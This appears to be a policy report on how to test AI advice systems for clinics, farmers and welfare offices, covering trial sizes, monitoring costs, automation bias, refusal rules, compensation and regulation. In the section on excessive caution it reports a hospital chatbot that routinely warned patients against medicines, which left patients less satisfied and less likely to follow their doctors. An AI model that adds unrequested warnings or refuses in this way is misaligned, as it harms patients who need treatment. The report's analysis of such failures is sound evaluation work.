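| Release it in stages, as a trial | Whether people use the advice and end up better off | Following up thousands of people |
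| Monitor it | Rare harms, and changes in the model or the place | Reviewers' pay for as long as the system runs |

The first step in testing is to choose what to compare the AI with, because that determines what counts as a pass. Existing care may be a low standard. According to research cited by Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

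The comparison should also include the best cheap alternative, such as the rule-based reminders that Penda's clinics in Nairobi used before they had a language model. Officials should write down what they will compare the product with before they see any results, because a supplier can nearly always find something worse.

### Local cases, including the untidy ones

A set of local test cases is fairly cheap. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues paid nurses about $0.48 to screen each case and linguists $1.13 to check it. An answer from a general practitioner cost $5.43, and each expert assessment of an answer cost $9.17. If two experts rate both the practitioner's answer and the model's, each case costs about $44, so 500 cost about $22,000, not counting training, phones and managers. The ministry can reuse the cases whenever the supplier changes the model, as long as it keeps them off the internet,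 where they could end up in training data.

The temptation is to remove cases that are hard to mark. The Rwandan nurses rejected 21% of theirs without recording why. Suppose that a model answers 95% of tidy cases safely but only 60% of untidy ones. A test without the untidy cases would report 5% unsafe answers, while health workers would receive

0.79 × 5% + 0.21 × 40% = 12%

Testers should keep untidy cases in the test set and report the results for them separately. In many of these cases the right response is a question or a referral, so experts have to decide in advance which missing fact matters. For example, when a recording is inaudible, the system passes if it asks the health worker to repeat it.

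### An unseen run

In an unseen run, the system receives real questions, photographs or claims while staff work as usual, and it stores its answers where staff cannot see them, so bad advice can't hurt anyone. Such a run would have revealed within days the problems that dark rooms and slow connections caused in the Thai eye clinics.

Somebody still has to establish the right answers. A farm service can ask an agronomist to call a sample of farmers back and advise them without seeing the model's answer. A welfare office can send inspectors to 500 households that the software flagged as ineligible and 500 that it did not, without telling the inspectors which are which. If 21% of flags are false, as in the record-matching example, visits to 500 flagged households will usually give an estimate between about 17% and 25%. The visits to unflagged households show how many ineligible households the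 software misses.

A clinic also needs a rule for urgent warnings. If the hidden system detects signs of meningitis that the clinician has missed, leaving the warning in a file until the study ends would be indefensible. A physician should read the most serious warnings the same day and telephone the clinic if necessary. This makes the study more expensive and slightly less hidden.

Running a tool without showing users its advice cannot reveal how they would respond to it. Penda's staff found one problem only by testing their tool with its alerts visible. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the next, unfinished section of the notes, creating what Korom and colleagues describe as a "painful cycle" of pop-ups. Engineers fixed this by changing when the checks ran.

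### How large a trial must be

The next step is to give the system to some staff or villages, chosen at random, and compare results with the rest. The size of such a trial depends mostly on how small a benefit it has to detect. Suppose that treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without the system and the ministry would consider a fall to 1.5% worthwhile. The number of patients needed in each arm is

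n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

or about 11,000 with a small allowance for missing data. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, as the Kenyan trial set out to do, takes only about 2,300, because the difference appears squared in the denominator.

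The formula treats every patient as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If m is 90 and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, and each arm needs about 21,000 patients. The Kenyan trial was planned with an assumed design effect of 1.5 and a target of 9,000 patients in total.

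A small group of clinicians cannot reach the required sample size by seeing more patients each. However many patients they treat, 50 clinicians provide at most as much information as 50/0.01 = 5,000 independent patients, less than half of what one arm needs. At 90 patients each, a trial with 42,000 patients requires about 467 clinicians, more than four times as many as Penda's trial had. A health ministry introducing a tool across several counties could run a trial of that size, but few private clinic chains could.

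A trial that measures a more common outcome needs far fewer people. In Kano, health workers wanted malaria tests for 54% of the patients tested in the study, although very few had malaria. A trial would need about 390 patients per arm, before any allowance for clustering, to detect a fall to 44%. But reducing unnecessary tests may not improve patients' health.

Staff should also agree in advance when they would stop. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the study early, after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending it. The researchers had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them.

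### What it means to find no harm

Finding no harm in a sample is less reassuring than it sounds. If a system harms a proportion p of the people who use it, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

This calculation, known as the rule of three, gives the 3% limit for a hundred good answers from a farming app. Even 1,000 cases without harm still allow a harm rate of up to 0.3%. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so at that rate the system would harm about three patients daily. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a service would need about 30,000 cases without harm.

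The rule depends on reviewers recognising harm. Soon after Penda introduced the first version of its tool, its own quality team examined 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. The later physician review of the same version judged 7.8% of responses harmful. If the true rate in the first audit had also been 7.8% and the team had used the same standard, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The two groups probably judged harm differently or reviewed different kinds of cases, since the later review covered only consultations in which a clinician had asked for advice. A ministry should have outsiders check some of the cases that a supplier's own staff have passed.

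### The cost of monitoring

Even a large trial will miss rare harms, so checking has to continue after release. Rutunda and colleagues calculated what it would cost to check every answer if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day. They assumed that a review would cost a tenth of what they had paid their experts, or about $0.92. With 240 working days, the bill comes to

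60,000 × 240 × $0.917 = $13.2 million a year

Generating the same 14.4 million answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $63,000 at the study's prices, so checking an answer costs roughly 200 times as much as generating it.

Sampling is much cheaper. Reviewing 1,000 random answers a month at the full $9.17 each would cost about $110,000 a year. If 5% of answers were harmful, each month's estimate of that rate would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure. But reviewers would see only one answer in 1,200, so sampling would measure how often the system fails while doing very little for the people who receive harmful answers.

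National samples also hide local problems. A sample of 1,000 answers spread evenly over Rwanda's 30 districts has about 33 from each. If reviewers find no harmful answers among a district's 33, the rule of three says with 95% confidence only that the harm rate there is below about 9%. Reviewers should therefore take extra cases from remote districts, minority languages and high-risk subjects such as newborn babies or pesticides, while keeping part of the sample random so that they can still estimate the national rate.

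Software can check every answer, though less reliably than human reviewers. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an advice system for Ghana in which extension officers review a model's recommendations on pests. The researchers compared an automated judge with the officers on 135 reports. The judge caught 16 of the 19 reports that the officers had substantially corrected and wrongly flagged two others. That is useful, but with only 19 such cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. The published accuracy is 91.9%, but these counts give 96%. Both accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that approved everything would have been right 86% of the time.

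Automated judges may also overrate other models. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits in Penda's 2025 study showed that the tool reduced treatment errors by 22%, while physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction.

A reasonable compromise is for software to screen every answer and for experts to review those it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. If the software flagged answers as often as it did in Ghana, experts in Rwanda would still have to review 1.9 million a year, costing about $1.8 million. The ministry would probably have to limit full reviews to the most serious flags.

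### People who accept faulty advice

Suppliers often describe a human decision-maker as the final safeguard. Experiments give little support for relying on one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases.

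The physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with altered advice named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

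The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better with no chatbot than with one that is wrong half the time. Real systems are wrong less often, which could make each error more dangerous, since people check less carefully when a system has usually been right.

An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, supports this concern. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

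| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers were still wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The clinical officers, nurses and village health workers whom AI is supposed to help in poor countries usually have much less training than radiologists.

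Explanations do not seem to help people spot wrong advice. In a study reported by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they used a deliberately biased model and to 63.9% when the model also gave explanations. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice that was right 75% of the time. People overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice with one display, and 35% and 23% with another. The display changed how often people followed the advice but barely changed how well they told good advice from bad. Across the experiment, two thirds of the advice people overrode was correct.

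### When a human reviewer helps

People in most of these experiments worked from the same case information as the AI. Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they have information the model lacks. In Ghana, 16 of the 19 reports that extension officers corrected needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide. The review process let the officers add local knowledge, including the names of products on sale in their region and exact dilutions, such as 30 to 40 millilitres per knapsack sprayer. They may still have missed some errors in the 116 reports they accepted. The researchers did not test this by planting errors.

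An official in Hyderabad who sees only that the software has linked a claimant to a car cannot check the link without visiting the claimant, because he is looking at the same records the software used. A physician in the capital who reviews advice for a village health worker may notice a dangerous dose, but she cannot know that a child was struggling to breathe if nobody wrote it down. Services should therefore choose reviewers according to the errors they expect, and have someone on site review anything that depends on the particular farm, patient or household.

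Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer may not be enough, since the health workers in Kano wrote their own plans first and were still poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that people are more likely to accept a computer's advice uncritically when they have a heavy workload and are short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more when the advice is hard to check.

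A service can cheaply measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding invented cases that contain known errors to their work and intercepting the results before they reach anyone. If the reviewers catch only 40% of the planted errors, the service should plan for them to miss most of the real ones.

### Local lists and rules for declining

Checking against a list can prevent some errors more easily than using a reviewer. Li and colleagues tested several versions of their system on 1,240 simulated pest reports. The small model alone followed all the pesticide rules in 62% of cases. Letting it search documents for relevant passages raised this to 71%, and letting it query a structured pesticide database raised it to 83%. A text search may find a page that mentions the right chemical, but a database query can show whether that chemical is registered for the crop at its current stage of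 growth.

An automated audit of each draft brought compliance to 89%, and reusing answers that experts had approved brought it to 94%. An open model that an extension service could run on its own computers improved from 44% to 86%. The scores came from the automated judge, so they are approximate, but the gains are large. A table of which weedkillers each crop tolerates would have blocked the mixture that killed the sesame in Anhui.

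Reusing approved answers saves experts' time because one review can serve many farmers. About 60% of the simulated questions closely matched an earlier case with the same crop, pest and growth stage. But an approved answer goes out of date when the regulator bans a product or pests become resistant, so each answer needs an expiry date. A list of drugs or farm inputs also needs an expiry date, and a named person to update it. The national register shows which products are legal, but only a shop, pharmacy or local officer can confirm what is in stock.

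The system also needs rules for when to decline. Let b be the benefit of correct advice and h the harm from wrong advice, both compared with what the person would do otherwise. Advice is worth giving if the probability that it is correct exceeds

h / (h + b)

If a good weedkiller recommendation is worth $10 to a farmer and a bad one destroys a crop worth $190, the system should make a recommendation only when it is at least 95% likely to be good. For a tip on storing maize, where the harm and benefit are about equal, 50% would be enough. The service has to check the model's confidence estimates against real outcomes, because fluency is not evidence that an answer is reliable. If one question to the farmer would settle the matter, the system should ask it before declining to answer. When it declines, it should give the farmer the phone number of someone who can help.

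Too much caution also does harm. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese hospital that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access became less satisfied and less likely to follow their doctors' instructions. Some of the warnings about antibiotics may have been sound. But in a village clinic without a laboratory, a patient warned off the drug and told to get a test may get neither. Services should count refusals and warnings by district and language, and treat an unusually high number as a fault.

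### Who pays for losses

A farmer who loses a crop to bad advice from an app usually has little chance of compensation. He would have to prove what the app told him, that the advice was negligent and that it caused the loss, and the company could point to the warning it displayed on the screen. In a clinic, the clinician who accepted the advice may be held liable instead, although the experiments suggest that many competent people would have accepted it too.

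*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes paying injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. It argues that services can reduce people's tendency to accept computer advice too readily but cannot reliably remove it. A farm service could compensate farmers in the same way. If it gave a million recommendations a season and one in 10,000 destroyed a crop worth $500, the losses would be $50,000, or five cents per recommendation. A government or donor could afford this, though it is expensive compared with the cost of generating an answer.

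If the state paid all the compensation, suppliers would have little reason to prevent errors, so they should pay more into the fund when claims against them rise. The farmer also needs a copy of the advice, for example in a text message with a reference number. Suppliers may respond to liability by making their systems refuse more questions, which is another reason to count refusals.

### Who can appeal

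Welfare offices often treat the right to appeal as protection against their software's mistakes. To use that right, a family has to learn of the decision, understand the reason, afford the journey and the lost wages, and produce evidence. Suppose that 80% of wrongly rejected families learn of the decision, 60% of those understand it, half of those can afford to appeal, and 70% of appeals succeed. Then the share who get their benefits back is

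0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17%

These percentages are invented, but they show why a small number of successful appeals is not evidence that a system is accurate. People with some schooling, a phone and help from a local charity are the most likely to get through all four stages, while the poorest, who need the benefit most, are the least likely.

Making a family disprove a record in the state's own database, as Bismillah Bee had to, makes matters worse. A fairer rule would require the office to show which record it relied on and why it believes the record belongs to the claimant. Amnesty International says that buying the software from a private company makes it harder for outsiders to examine and leaves claimants "stuck in a bureaucratic maze". It has documented similar harm in Serbia, where people lost social assistance after the government introduced a central registry, and in the Netherlands,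 where the tax authorities' system wrongly penalised thousands of parents.

### Stopping benefits or verifying first

An office that stops benefits as soon as software flags a family leaves the family to correct the mistake. An office that verifies first keeps paying until an inspector has visited. The figures below compare the two for the earlier example, in which a state flagged 180,000 ineligible households and 49,000 eligible ones. They assume that:

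- the benefit is worth 468 rupees a month;
- verification takes three months and costs 200 rupees per household;
- 17% of families whose benefits were wrongly stopped get them back, after six months.

| | Stop first | Verify first |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The family | The office |
| Benefits that eligible families lose in the first year | 252 million rupees | None, if inspectors are accurate |
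| Benefits paid to ineligible families during checks | None | 253 million rupees |
| Cost of visits | None | 46 million rupees |
| Benefits that eligible families lose in each later year | 229 million rupees | None, if inspectors are accurate |

Telangana stopped food aid first and checked later. In the first year, stopping first withholds about as much as checking first wastes. But checking first is a one-time expense for the treasury, which may recover part of it, while the losses from stopping first continue every year and fall on families that need the food.

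The best argument for stopping payments before checking a case is that inspectors take bribes. An office can reduce that risk by assigning inspectors at random, sending a second inspector to a sample of homes, and requiring written reasons whether inspectors accept or overrule the software. The need for speed may justify a temporary stop in a few cases, such as a sudden surge of claims paid into one bank account. A recorded death does not require a stop, because an official can visit or telephone first. That check would have spared Dhuli Chand from holding a wedding procession to prove he was alive.

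For Kenya's health insurance, the equivalent of verifying first would be to charge families the minimum premium while their appeals are pending. A family that lost its appeal would owe the difference, which should discourage people from appealing just to delay payment.

### Official rules and guidance

Most official documents about AI in these fields are advice, and the binding rules mainly concern personal data.

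| | Binding | Guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | No rules specific to AI | Guidance on AI in health (2021) and on large multimodal models (2024) |
| African Union | A data protection convention, in countries that have ratified it | A continental AI strategy (2024) |
| India | Laws on data protection, medical devices and food security | National AI governance guidelines (2025) |
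| Kenya | The Data Protection Act and its regulations | An AI bill, now stalled, and a medical software guideline whose status is unclear |

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance recommends that governments require independent audits after the large-scale release of general-purpose models in health care. These audits match the last step in the sequence, but governments can ignore the recommendation. The African Union's strategy likewise encourages member states to write their own rules. The Union's data protection convention, in force since 2023, has more legal weight and restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Ghana, Rwanda and Togo have ratified it.

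If an organisation is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires it to ensure that the data are complete and accurate. That could help a person whom software has confused with a car owner. The Act does not give people a right to have a human make the decision. Rules published in November 2025 allowed 18 months before the Act's main duties took effect. India's food-security law already provides for district officers to hear complaints about rations, whether software or a clerk made the mistake.

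Kenya's *Data Protection Act* is stronger on automated decisions. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person in writing. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The organisation must consider the information they supply and report the outcome in writing. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can also have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, which is close to a right to have data verified before it is used.

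People can complain to the Data Commissioner orally, which helps those who cannot write, and the Commissioner must finish handling the complaint within 90 days. The organisation only has to respond within a "reasonable" time. The Act's protection covers only solely automated decisions, so an office can easily weaken it by having a clerk approve each result and arguing that the protection no longer applies. Welfare offices may also try to rely on the Act's exemption for processing that is necessary in the public interest.

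Kenya's rules for medical software are less settled. When Penda ran its trial, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that the tool was outside its remit. The Star (2026) reported in April that the Board had published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove that it is safe and accurate before they sell it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. But in May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) described such rules as still being drafted.

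The guideline also calls for developers to train AI on Kenyan data. This would help where data are scarce, but local training data did not prevent the errors in the premium formula. Requiring tests with Kenyan patients would be more useful.

Broader legislation has stalled in Kenya. The Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an AI commissioner to audit systems and monitor them after release (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026*, 2026). High-risk uses, including health care and public administration, would also need risk and human rights assessments before deployment, and organisations would have to keep records of inputs and performance for at least five years (Chambers, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). A Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it thought that fines of up to five million shillings, possible prison terms and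 heavy compliance duties would drive out small developers (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). Whitehead reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026).

The committee's concern about cost is fair, because a start-up can probably pay $22,000 for a set of local cases but cannot fund a trial with 42,000 patients. Governments and donors that want small local developers to survive will have to pay for the large trials or let several developers share one.

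### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and people may die or lose income while they wait for a system that works. If the Kenyan trial's best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, delaying the system by a year at 1,000 visits a day would lead to about 1,800 additional failures at Penda alone, though most would be lingering symptoms rather than serious harm. The trial's range also includes one extra failure per 1,000, in which case the delay would prevent about 365 failures. In farming, a service as good as Odisha's Ama Krushi, which raised the value of harvests by about $39 per farmer, would add about $3.9 million to the harvests of 100,000 farmers.

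Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and was published in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. A ministry would never finish testing if it repeated every step for each new model. It could instead rerun its local cases and a short unseen run whenever the model changes, and repeat the trial only when the tool's purpose or the way staff use it changes substantially.

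A staged release need not cause much delay. Few services can train all their staff or reach every village at once, so some people have to wait anyway. If a lottery decides the order, the people still waiting can serve as the control group at almost no extra cost. Enrolment can also be quick, as in the Kenyan trial, which enrolled its patients in 12 weeks.

The amount of testing should also depend on how much the system could harm people. A farm service that offers planting tips, does not recommend chemicals and refers difficult questions to an officer could reasonably start after a few weeks of tests. A tool that nurses use to decide whether to refer a sick baby needs considerably more testing. The objection that testing delays useful systems is weakest for software that cancels benefits, because eligible families keep receiving food while the office tests it.
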